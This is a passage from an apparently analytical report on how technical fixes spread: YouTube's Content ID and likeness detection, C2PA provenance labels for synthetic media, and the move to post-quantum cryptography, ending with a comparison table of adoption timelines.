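Notice and takedown had harmed lawful speech too. In October 2008 John McCain's presidential campaign complained that YouTube was removing its videos because they contained clips of news broadcasts. Content ID is often gentler, since most claims leave the video online. But for a reviewer who makes a living from advertising, losing a video's revenue may be nearly as bad as losing the video.

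### Who gets to use it

YouTube limits Content ID to companies that own large catalogues, such as studios and record labels, and can run a complicated matching system. In 2025, 295,531 other rightsholders asked for removals through a public web form. A third option, the Copyright Match Tool, finds copies and lets the owner request their removal but, unlike Content ID, doesn't offer the advertising revenue. A small label can get into Content ID through an intermediary, usually for a fee or a share of the income.

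YouTube has good reason to vet its partners. In the second half of 2023, its staff judged more than 6% of the removals requested through the web form to be abusive, for instance as attempts to take down a competitor's video. That was over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. An abuser with access to Content ID could block thousands of videos, or take their revenue, with a single file.

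The restriction still favours large owners. Arnórsson and colleagues found that Content ID flagged about 90% of the works represented by major labels and roughly 50% of the others. Part of this difference may be due to small owners deciding that joining was not worth it, rather than to YouTube's rules.

Large copyright owners have complaints as well. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes research on unauthorised uploads that had collected more than 250 million views. The uploads included Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, which over 200,000 people had watched on YouTube. A YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed. Uploaders evade the system by mirroring the picture, adding a frame, shifting the colours or changing the pitch of the sound. YouTube can loosen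 the matching to catch these copies, but that would produce more false claims.

### Smaller sites and Article 17

YouTube has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools. Public Knowledge predicted in October 2007 that Content ID would raise the standard expected of every other service that carried copyrighted works. A small site doesn't have to match YouTube's spending because it can buy a filter, as YouTube did from Audible Magic, but it can't buy YouTube's agreements with rightsholders or an advertising business large enough to make rightsholders prefer payment to having videos removed.

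The European Union made filtering close to a legal duty in 2019, twelve years after YouTube released Content ID. Under Article 17 of its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, a large sharing site is liable for infringing uploads unless it makes its best efforts to get licences and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. It must also act quickly on notices and prevent the same material from returning. The directive measures these efforts against "high industry standards", which in practice means the kind of filter YouTube and a few other large companies already run.

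The EU's Article 17 addresses two of the problems with Content ID. Services that are less than three years old and have an annual turnover below €10 million face lighter duties. Sites must also not block lawful uploads, including quotation and parody, although filters can't reliably recognise either. Article 17 doesn't set a technical standard for meeting these duties. YouTube, which had opposed mandates in 2007, probably found it easier to comply than a new rival would.

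### From songs to faces and voices

Content ID cannot find a fake video of a politician if the video copies no existing recording. To find such videos, YouTube developed likeness detection, which searches for a person instead of a work. YouTube announced the project with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and opened the tool to members of its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. It extended access to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 and to all creators aged 18 or over in May (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

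To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short selfie video, which YouTube uses to make a mathematical template of the face. YouTube scans each new upload once for matching faces, but does not search older videos. The person reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video. YouTube may refuse, for example if the video is a parody. To find enrolled people, YouTube also has to scan the faces of everyone else in a video, including children. It says it discards those scans immediately.

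In August 2026 YouTube also described likeness claims, which can block a video completely. An uploader can object on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it was not altered or made with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, notes that the person depicted cannot choose to take a share of the revenue instead of blocking the video. Likeness claims therefore lack the payments that made Content ID attractive to record labels, although people who want a fake removed may not care.

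YouTube added voice matching later, in September 2026, to improve the accuracy of likeness detection, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December, YouTube executive Diab announced a tool that finds AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice (*How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026). The artist can ask for removal or leave the recording up. Diab presents Content ID as the model for the tool.

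There is little evidence yet of how well likeness detection works. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube called the number of removals "very small". The number could be small because harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, because the tool misses them, or because it mostly finds genuine footage, which YouTube warns can happen.

YouTube is again ahead of the law, since the United States has no federal rules on likeness comparable to those on copyright, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). YouTube supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Each company is building its own search. TikTok launched a tool for public figures worldwide on 20 November 2026, ahead of European elections in 2027, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool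 to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Enrolling with YouTube does not protect a candidate on TikTok, and neither search covers a fake that spreads through private messages, where only information attached to the file itself could travel with it.

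## Synthetic media and provenance standards

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching *provenance* to a file, meaning verifiable information about where the file came from and how it has changed since. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-authentication company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. It combined two projects from 2019, one by Adobe to help creators claim their work and one by Microsoft and the BBC to counter disinformation in news. C2PA released a draft in September 2021 and a full specification in January 2022. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public later that year.

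The C2PA standard came early for AI-generated pictures, when hardly any of those it would have to deal with existed, but decades late for pictures in general. People had put photographs on the web without proof of origin since the early 1990s, and by 2021 nearly every camera, editing program, website and social network handled pictures without it. Many photographs carried metadata, such as the date or the photographer's name, but anyone could edit it. C2PA therefore had to retrofit the entire chain from camera to reader.

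### One photograph from camera to feed

A press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials, C2PA's name for the information attached to a file. The camera calculates a hash of the file, the same kind of exact code that YouTube once used to recognise removed videos. It also writes a list of *assertions*, which are single statements such as the camera's model. It ties the assertions together in a *claim* and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the *manifest*. A separate time-stamping service can certify when the signing took place (Wersényi and Koech, 2026, *Content Credentials*). An AI image generator writes the same kind of manifest, with an assertion that the picture is AI-generated.

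The photographer then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. The program can't rewrite the camera's manifest without breaking the signature, so it adds a second manifest, signed with its own key, that lists the edits and refers back to the original. If the photographer wants to hide one of the first manifest's assertions, the program can delete it and record the deletion in the new manifest.

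Next, the newspaper's website makes a smaller copy so that the page loads faster. The copy has different bytes, so if the website's software carries the manifest across, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Other software discards the manifest, as some social networks do on upload, and a screenshot doesn't include it either. People who see the picture without its manifest can't tell whether it ever had one. Caller ID tokens disappear in much the same way when a phone company on the call's route uses older equipment.

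### What the signature proves

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results a checking tool may give. "Valid" means that nobody has altered the picture or its manifest since signing. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. The third result is that the tool found no credentials.

Neither positive result shows that the assertions are true. Trust in a picture still depends on trust in whoever signed it, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft, one of the coalition's founders. A level A signature on a phone call has the same weakness. A photographer could also point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) addresses this by checking that the subject was a real, three-dimensional object.

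The security of a signature depends heavily on where the signing happens. A company that generates and signs an image on its own servers controls the whole process. On a personal computer, the owner has administrator rights and can replace the signing program or get another program to use the key. Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect a tampered device. Since version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA dated 5 January 2026, signing certificates have carried a security level, but Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how to show that level to the public.

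Young and colleagues also describe attacks that don't require breaking the cryptography. In one, the attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to erase a trivial detail. The tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. A platform that reduces this record to an "AI" label then discredits a real event. They propose showing readers the original and where it was edited, which requires the platform to keep the full manifest.

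In the opposite attack, someone strips the manifest from an AI-generated image and re-signs the image with a stolen certificate, adding an assertion that a camera took it. A checking tool will catch this only if somebody has noticed and reported the theft.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA deals with stripping by keeping a copy of the manifest in a database and linking the picture to it. One way to link them is an invisible watermark, a pattern of slight pixel changes that an encoder adds and a matching decoder can read. Google's SynthID is the best-known example, and EBU (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, lists it among the earlier systems, before the detectors that Meta and TikTok introduced in 2026. A watermark holds too little data for a whole manifest, but it can hold an identifier that a checking tool uses to look up the stored copy.

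The other way is fingerprinting, the method behind Content ID. The signer stores the picture's fingerprint, and a tool later calculates the copy's fingerprint and searches for a match. This doesn't require changing the picture.

Watermarks are attractive because they generally survive compression and screenshots. But Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of image quality, and other work in which ordinary AI editing destroyed watermarks designed to be robust. An attacker who can query a decoder repeatedly may also learn the pattern and forge it on a genuine photograph. Keeping the decoder private reduces this risk but prevents the public from checking for watermarks.

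Fingerprinting has different weaknesses. Two unlike pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore recommend using the method only for forensic work and having a person review the matches.

Even a successful recovery may not help the flood picture much. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from checking the manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the file's hash matched the one in a signed manifest. A recompressed copy can't meet that condition, because its bytes have changed. The watermark may lead to the right manifest, but the tool can't rule out that someone altered the picture along the way. Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to the public, which protects readers from false assurance but leaves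 them without provenance information for many honest copies.

Manifests and watermarks don't work for pictures that never had them. Anyone can run an open-source image generator at home and leave out both.

### Who has joined, and what they built

Most large technology companies joined C2PA's steering committee only after AI generators had spread. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024. Version 2.3 extended Content Credentials to live video and plain text, and version 2.4 was current by July 2026.

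TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok to start automatically labeling AI-generated content* repeats TikTok's statement that it was the first video-sharing platform to do so. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, when C2PA (2026) reported that the platform had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure also includes items labelled through watermarks or by their creators, so it doesn't show how many Content Credentials TikTok found.

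Cameras that can sign their images include the Leica M11-P, the Nikon Z6 III and the Canon EOS R1, and Google's Pixel 10 phone can too. Sony's service covered only still images as of December 2026. In October, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the British government announced a trial on some of its own material.

In February 2026 C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with "live applications of Content Credentials", but by 14 May its conformance programme, which tests whether products implement the standard correctly and securely, had passed 54 products from 31 companies. The programme was less than a year old and had a queue, so there were certainly more than 54 working products. But only their makers vouch for the untested ones, and C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration.

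### Fifteen images out of 6,845

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, measures how many manifests reach readers. Its Metawatch project downloads images from news sites around the world and checks each file for a manifest. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had one.

Four of the 15 manifests came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share would be about 0.16%. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design tool, two. No camera maker had signed any, although an Adobe signature may have been added after a camera's. Thirteen manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was attached to an image that somebody had changed after signing.

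Metawatch examined files as websites deliver them, so it can't distinguish a photograph that never had a manifest from one that lost it in the newspaper's publishing system. It also doesn't look for watermarks. The count rose from four images on 19 May 2026 to 15 on 1 July, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a trend.

### How often platforms label AI images

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated material. In its first audit, it published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%.

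In March 2026 Indicator repeated its labelling test with more than 200 images and videos from tools made by Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the previous test.

IPTC (2026) traced much of the failure to mismatched formats.

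| Generator | How it marked images | Platforms that picked up the mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler form | LinkedIn, Pinterest, YouTube |
| Google Gemini | C2PA manifest, more complex form | LinkedIn, but not Pinterest |
| Meta AI | ordinary IPTC metadata, unsigned | Pinterest, and Instagram for some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, consistent with their scores of 67%. OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could read only one. Meta's tool wrote no C2PA manifest, though Meta has a seat on the steering committee. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all adopted some way of marking their images, but platforms failed to read many of the marks.

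These were easy cases, since Indicator used well-known tools and made no attempt to hide the marks. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined other people's posts instead. It found labels on about half of the synthetic images in TikTok's top search results and on 23% of those on Instagram, although the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

YouTube has started to label AI-generated videos even when their creators don't disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). A label doesn't reduce a video's recommendations or advertising income. Creators who use AI openly therefore have little reason to strip the mark, but YouTube's rule doesn't penalise those who do.

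### Legal duties in Europe and California

Until 2026, labelling synthetic media was almost entirely voluntary. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires the makers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses such a system to make and publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

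Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems gave makers of generative AI until 2 December to make their output detectable. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and 82 signatories of its section on marking agreed to build a public detector.

California's AI Transparency Act, which covers generators with more than a million monthly users, also began on 2 August. Legislators passed it in 2024 with a start date of 1 January 2026, then postponed it in October 2025. It phases in its duties:

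| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | makers of large AI generators | put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool |
| 1 January 2027 | large online platforms | detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where feasible and show it to users |
| 1 January 2027 | sites that host AI generators | stop knowingly offering generators that leave out the required disclosures |
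| 1 January 2028 | makers of cameras and recorders | give buyers the option of attaching provenance data |

The hidden disclosure must identify the maker and the system, give the date and carry a unique identifier. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that state authorities can seek civil penalties but private citizens can't sue.

The platform duty is probably the most important of these, because it covers the point where many manifests disappear. If four programs handle a picture in turn and each preserves the manifest nine times out of ten, only about 66% of manifests survive. Article 50 has no comparable duty for platforms. China's rules on synthetic media go further and prohibit people from deleting or concealing the labels.

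Young and colleagues object that the Californian law asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, which they consider beyond current technology. They also fear that platforms will meet their 2027 duty by displaying unsigned metadata, which anyone can forge. IPTC recommends that generators write both signed and unsigned metadata so that more platforms notice at least one. This makes sense for a label saying that a picture is AI-generated, because few forgers would add one to their own fakes, though someone could easily add one to a real photograph to discredit it. An unsigned label saying that a camera took the picture should be given no weight.

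The duty to offer a public detection tool also conflicts with Young and colleagues' advice to add safeguards before opening a watermark decoder to everyone. Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, examined thirteen companies that passed California's threshold. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six companies' tools recognised every image from its own company's generator. Each tool is built to recognise only its own company's output, so a reader who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try them all.

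### Whether a missing label can mean anything

Supporters of the standard can fairly say that it is young, and they can read 0.22% as the start of an ordinary adoption curve. Metawatch took its latest sample four and a half years after the first specification, whereas HTTPS and DMARC both took more than a decade to become common. The provenance coalition also includes gatekeepers, and provenance, unlike HTTPS, has laws with deadlines behind it. Platforms labelled more in March 2026 than in October 2025.

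Provenance is harder to add late than HTTPS was. An old website can install a certificate at any time, but nobody can go back and sign a 2015 photograph at the moment of capture. A manifest added now would show only what the signer chooses to state about the photograph's past. People who make deceptive fakes also have good reason to use tools that leave no mark, and the coalition's members cannot make them adopt the standard.

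To calculate how high adoption would have to go, suppose that 1 image in 100 is a deceptive fake and that fakes never carry credentials. Only the 0.22% in the table is measured.

| Share of genuine images with credentials | Chance that an image without them is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% |

At 90% adoption, more than nine out of ten unlabelled images would still be genuine. Chrome waited until nearly all page loads were encrypted before it warned users about unencrypted ones, and labelling is unlikely to become that common while old pictures, screenshots and ordinary phones remain in use. C2PA's advice to treat content without credentials "cautiously" would at present cast suspicion on almost every news photograph. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain, takes the better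 view that a lack of provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy.

Labels on AI-generated images may lead people to assume that unlabelled images are real. California Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Transparency Act, raised this concern in support of a bill to amend the act. The bill would drop the duty to offer visible labels and require hidden labels to work with widely adopted standards, according to an Assembly committee's analysis (*SB 1000*, 2026).

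A missing credential can suggest a fake when the supposed source is known to sign everything. The NSA makes this point about people who sign their media consistently, because a fake in their name then stands out. An email's recipient can look up whether the supposed sender signs their mail, but a picture has no "From" line to look up. A broadcaster can still announce that it signs all its footage. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes C2PA's role as shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real, and discusses Ukraine's public broadcaster in wartime.

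Provenance labels could well spread slowly, as earlier standards did, and eventually make it much easier to confirm that pictures from news organisations and governments are genuine. But a missing label on a stranger's picture will probably never be good evidence of anything.

### The privacy objection

A record of who took a picture, when, and with which device could expose a protester or a source to the people they are documenting. Adding this record by default would increase the risk, since many users wouldn't know it was there.

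C2PA responds that its system is voluntary and doesn't require anyone's name. C2PA (2025) describes its aim as "opt-in" adoption that meets privacy requirements, and creators decide how much to include. A camera or program can sign a manifest using its maker's certificate, and editing software can later remove individual assertions. California's law takes a similar approach. It separates data about the system that made a file from data that could identify a user, and it restricts detection tools from keeping data that could identify a user. It requires camera makers to offer the option of attaching provenance, but owners don't have to use it.

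Making Content Credentials optional lets people limit what a file reveals, but it does less to relieve the pressure to disclose. The NSA and its partners expect that if the credentials become widespread, the public may come to suspect media without them. Young and colleagues give the example of a citizen who films an atrocity without access to provenance tools. The footage might be dismissed for lacking credentials, even though they are optional. The pressure to include credentials therefore grows as adoption rises, which is another reason for platforms not to treat missing credentials as a warning sign.

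A narrower concern is that a company might match the unique identifier in every AI-generated image to the account that requested the image. Some people would welcome this as a way to trace abuse. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a statement from Becker's office, promises that consumers will be able to determine "in many cases, who created" a piece of content, which is hard to reconcile with the law's own limits on personal data.

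## Replacing cryptography before quantum computers can break it

Nearly all the signatures that protect email, websites, phone calls and Content Credentials rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both methods, but nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacement standards in August 2024, so in this case the standards came before most of the harm.

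The replacement still came long after the practice was entrenched. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could defeat both methods, when the public web was three years old. Companies kept building on them for thirty years. That was reasonable at first, since quantum computers were hypothetical and the alternatives were bulky or poorly tested.

### How a quantum computer would find a private key

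An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. N commonly has 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a number that large in a useful time.

Shor's method replaces factoring with a search for a repeating pattern. Take N = 15 and divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has length 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, and those are the secret primes. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.)

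When N has 617 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a vast number of powers in one combined state, then apply an operation that mostly cancels out the wrong pattern lengths, so a measurement probably reveals the right one. Elliptic-curve keys use a different kind of arithmetic to hide a secret number, but Shor's method finds it in much the same way.

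Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides already share a key, are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. In the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) do not expect to replace them.

A future quantum computer could expose data sent today. A browser and a website agree on a new key at the start of each connection, and an eavesdropper can store the whole exchange until a quantum computer can break it. Moody and colleagues call this "harvest now, decrypt later". If a clinic sent a medical record in 2020 that must stay secret for thirty years, a quantum computer built before 2050 could expose it, and no later upgrade can protect the stored copy. Signatures don't carry this risk because a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the attack, so a certificate forged in 2040 can't compromise a connection made in 2026.

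### The open competition

NIST asked cryptographers for replacement algorithms in December 2016. It received 82 entries by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69. The entrants published their designs in full, and anyone could try to break them. NIST narrowed the field over three rounds and chose four algorithms in July 2022. Three became standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call.

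| Standard | Job | Mathematical basis |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | lets two computers agree on a secret key | structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| ML-DSA | signatures | structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA | signatures | hash functions |

Moody and colleagues warn that moving from a standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years, which would mean 2034 to 2044. Their draft sets dates for retiring the old algorithms. According to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), RSA with 617-digit numbers becomes "deprecated" (permitted but discouraged) after 2030 and forbidden after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the document as a draft in August 2026, though vendors tend to present these dates as settled.

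The US government has since set earlier dates for its most important systems. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), cites harvested data as one of its reasons. According to The Hacker News (2026), agencies must move key exchange to quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031, instead of by the earlier target of 2035. Classified and military systems follow a separate schedule.

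### What the reviewers caught

SIKE was an attractive candidate for key exchange because its keys were very small. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two related elliptic curves, an idea from 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary, non-quantum processor.

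That February, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. If NIST had picked its winners in 2019, both schemes would have been candidates. The email engineers of 2004, by contrast, had six months to choose a method and little experience with any of the options.

Google and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, had tested SIKE on real connections in 2019. They used it in a *hybrid*, which combined its key with one from an elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker would have to break both. When SIKE was broken, that traffic was therefore still as secure as it would have been with the elliptic-curve exchange alone.

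NIST later opened a second contest for more signature schemes, and one of the entrants was HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so a key that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. The model needed about 60 hours to find it, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication, and no website or product had to change anything.

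The cryptographer Matthew Green notes on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so researchers can confirm the result quickly by sending each other the code. Green also wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026), because the world is still choosing its new algorithms, as long as AI doesn't end up undermining all the hard problems at once.

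That condition was tested on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the standards are not compromised. The algorithm beats earlier attacks only on enormous lattices. Against the lattices the standards use, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, far more than earlier attacks. The group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will matter in practice.

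The group still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old ones. It also recommends hybrids, software that can swap algorithms quickly, and more standards based on different mathematics. NIST took a step toward the last of these in March 2025, when it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### Why key exchange moved and certificates did not

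On 4 December 2026, GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used quantum-resistant key exchange. Cloudflare (2026) put the share at just over 65% in April. The 73% figure covers only the connection from the browser to Cloudflare, and the connection from there to the website's own server may still use the old method. ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method, also protects messages in Signal and iMessage.

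Those same connections still prove the website's identity with old-style certificates. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reports that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, but it is almost unused on the public web. Ryan explains that key exchange was more urgent because attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later, while forging signatures requires a working quantum computer. That is part of the reason, but key exchange was also much easier to change.

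Only the browser and the server take part in a key exchange. The browser offers both the old and new methods, and the server picks the new one if it can. Cloudflare switched on the new method for all its customers' sites in 2022, and Chrome did so for desktop users in April 2024, with a draft version of ML-KEM. Website owners did not have to do anything. Each connection that used the new method was immediately protected against later decryption, however many others still used the old one, so in the adoption model there was almost no threshold to cross.

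A certificate also involves the certificate authority, browser makers' lists of trusted authorities, and public logs of new certificates. Authorities keep their signing keys in special hardware, which manufacturers must upgrade or redesign. The size of the signatures and keys is another problem. The table uses their published sizes and assumes a typical connection, in which the browser needs five signatures and two public keys to check the site's identity.

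| Data sent | Elliptic curves | Quantum-resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, both directions | 64 bytes | 2,272 bytes (ML-KEM-768) |
| Proof of identity | about 450 bytes | about 14,700 bytes (ML-DSA-44) |

A server typically sends about 14,600 bytes before waiting for an acknowledgement, so the signatures alone could delay every new connection.

Engineers at the IETF are working on a remedy called Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority puts a large batch of certificates in a log and combines their hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until one value remains. It signs that value, and browsers fetch the signed value in advance. Each site then sends only a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. For a million certificates, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The proof, the site's own key and its signature total about 4,400 bytes.

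Getting a quantum-resistant certificate doesn't by itself protect a site from impersonation, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-style certificate for the site and fool any browser that still accepts that style. Ozment and Schechter's Bob had the same problem with unsigned mail. The new certificate protects the site only once browsers refuse old ones, which they can't do while nearly every site depends on them. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March 2027, but Chrome won't trust them until it approves Cloudflare to issue them.

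### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. In a separate joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's schedule already included a deadline of 1 January.

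Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had planned to finish their own migration several years from now but will instead finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Cloudflare (2026) had already moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

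These dates were possible because the replacement was finished, so the agencies could name the standards to adopt in the same announcement as the warning. If NIST had issued its call for entries in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, the standards would have appeared in August 2034. Its cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, and their work turned out to help against AI-assisted mathematics as well. This was partly luck, because the new weaknesses could have been in lattices. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards after assessing Anthropic's published results, but it wants cryptographers to re-examine their projections in light of what AI can now do.

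If weaknesses in the old cryptography let someone decrypt traffic, recordings made before the migration remain at risk, however quickly everyone adopts the new standard.

Whether they do is not public. The two companies named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not disclosed how much computing an attack would take. The clearest hint came from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom the companies or the government had briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Prince's advice is compatible with the agencies' calmer assessment if the discoveries weaken these algorithms without yet making an attack practical.

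Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the December findings are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. The public must therefore rely largely on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists, but outsiders have to take the findings on trust, unlike the HAWK attack, which anyone could check by running it.

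The companies have a good reason to keep their methods secret. HAWK protected nothing, but RSA and elliptic curves protect most of the internet, and attackers could use a published method long before most owners had migrated. Secrecy makes it somewhat harder for owners to decide which systems to fix first, but the advice to replace all of their RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography would probably be the same if they knew more.

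## What determined how fast each fix was adopted

Twenty months after NIST published its quantum-resistant standards, about 65% of human connections to Cloudflare used the new key exchange. Encrypted web pages took more than twenty years to reach a similar share. The table compares all six cases by the dates of wide use, documented harm, published fix and first enforcement.

| | Forged email | Unencrypted web traffic | Spoofed phone numbers | Infringing uploads | Unlabelled synthetic media | Quantum-vulnerable cryptography |
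|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | after 1982 | after 1991 | before 2009 | 2005 | early 1990s for web photographs, 2022 for AI images | after 1995 |
| Harm documented | by 2003 | 2010, for ordinary pages | by 2009 | 2006 | 2019 | 1994, in theory |
| Fix published | 2015 (DMARC) | by July 1995 (SSL) | 2018 | October 2007 (private tool) | January 2022 | August 2024 |
| First enforcement | 2017 for US agencies, 2024 for bulk senders | January 2017 (Chrome's first labels) | June 2021 | October 2007 | August 2026 | January 2027, for US classified systems |
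| Lag from use to fix | up to 33 years | up to 4 years | at least 9 years | under 3 years | about 30 years for photographs, none for AI images | up to 29 years |
| Lag from fix to enforcement | 2 years, then 9 | about 21½ years | 3 years | none | 4½ years | about 2½ years |
| Adoption rose after | the 2017 order and the 2024 sender rules | disclosures (2013), free certificates (2015), labels (2017) | probably the 2021 deadline | YouTube switched the tool on | no clear rise yet | Cloudflare and Chrome changed their defaults (2022–2024) |
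| Latest adoption | 46% of the top million domains publish DMARC | 92% of Firefox page loads | 55% of calls between carriers arrive signed | all new uploads | 0.22% of sampled news images | 73% of human connections to Cloudflare, but almost no website certificates |
| Latest enforcement | 22% of the top million ask for quarantine or rejection | Chrome warns before opening unencrypted public sites | no general rule to block unsigned calls | 2.5 billion claims in 2025 | platforms label 14–67% of test AI images | nearly all sites and browsers still accept old certificates |

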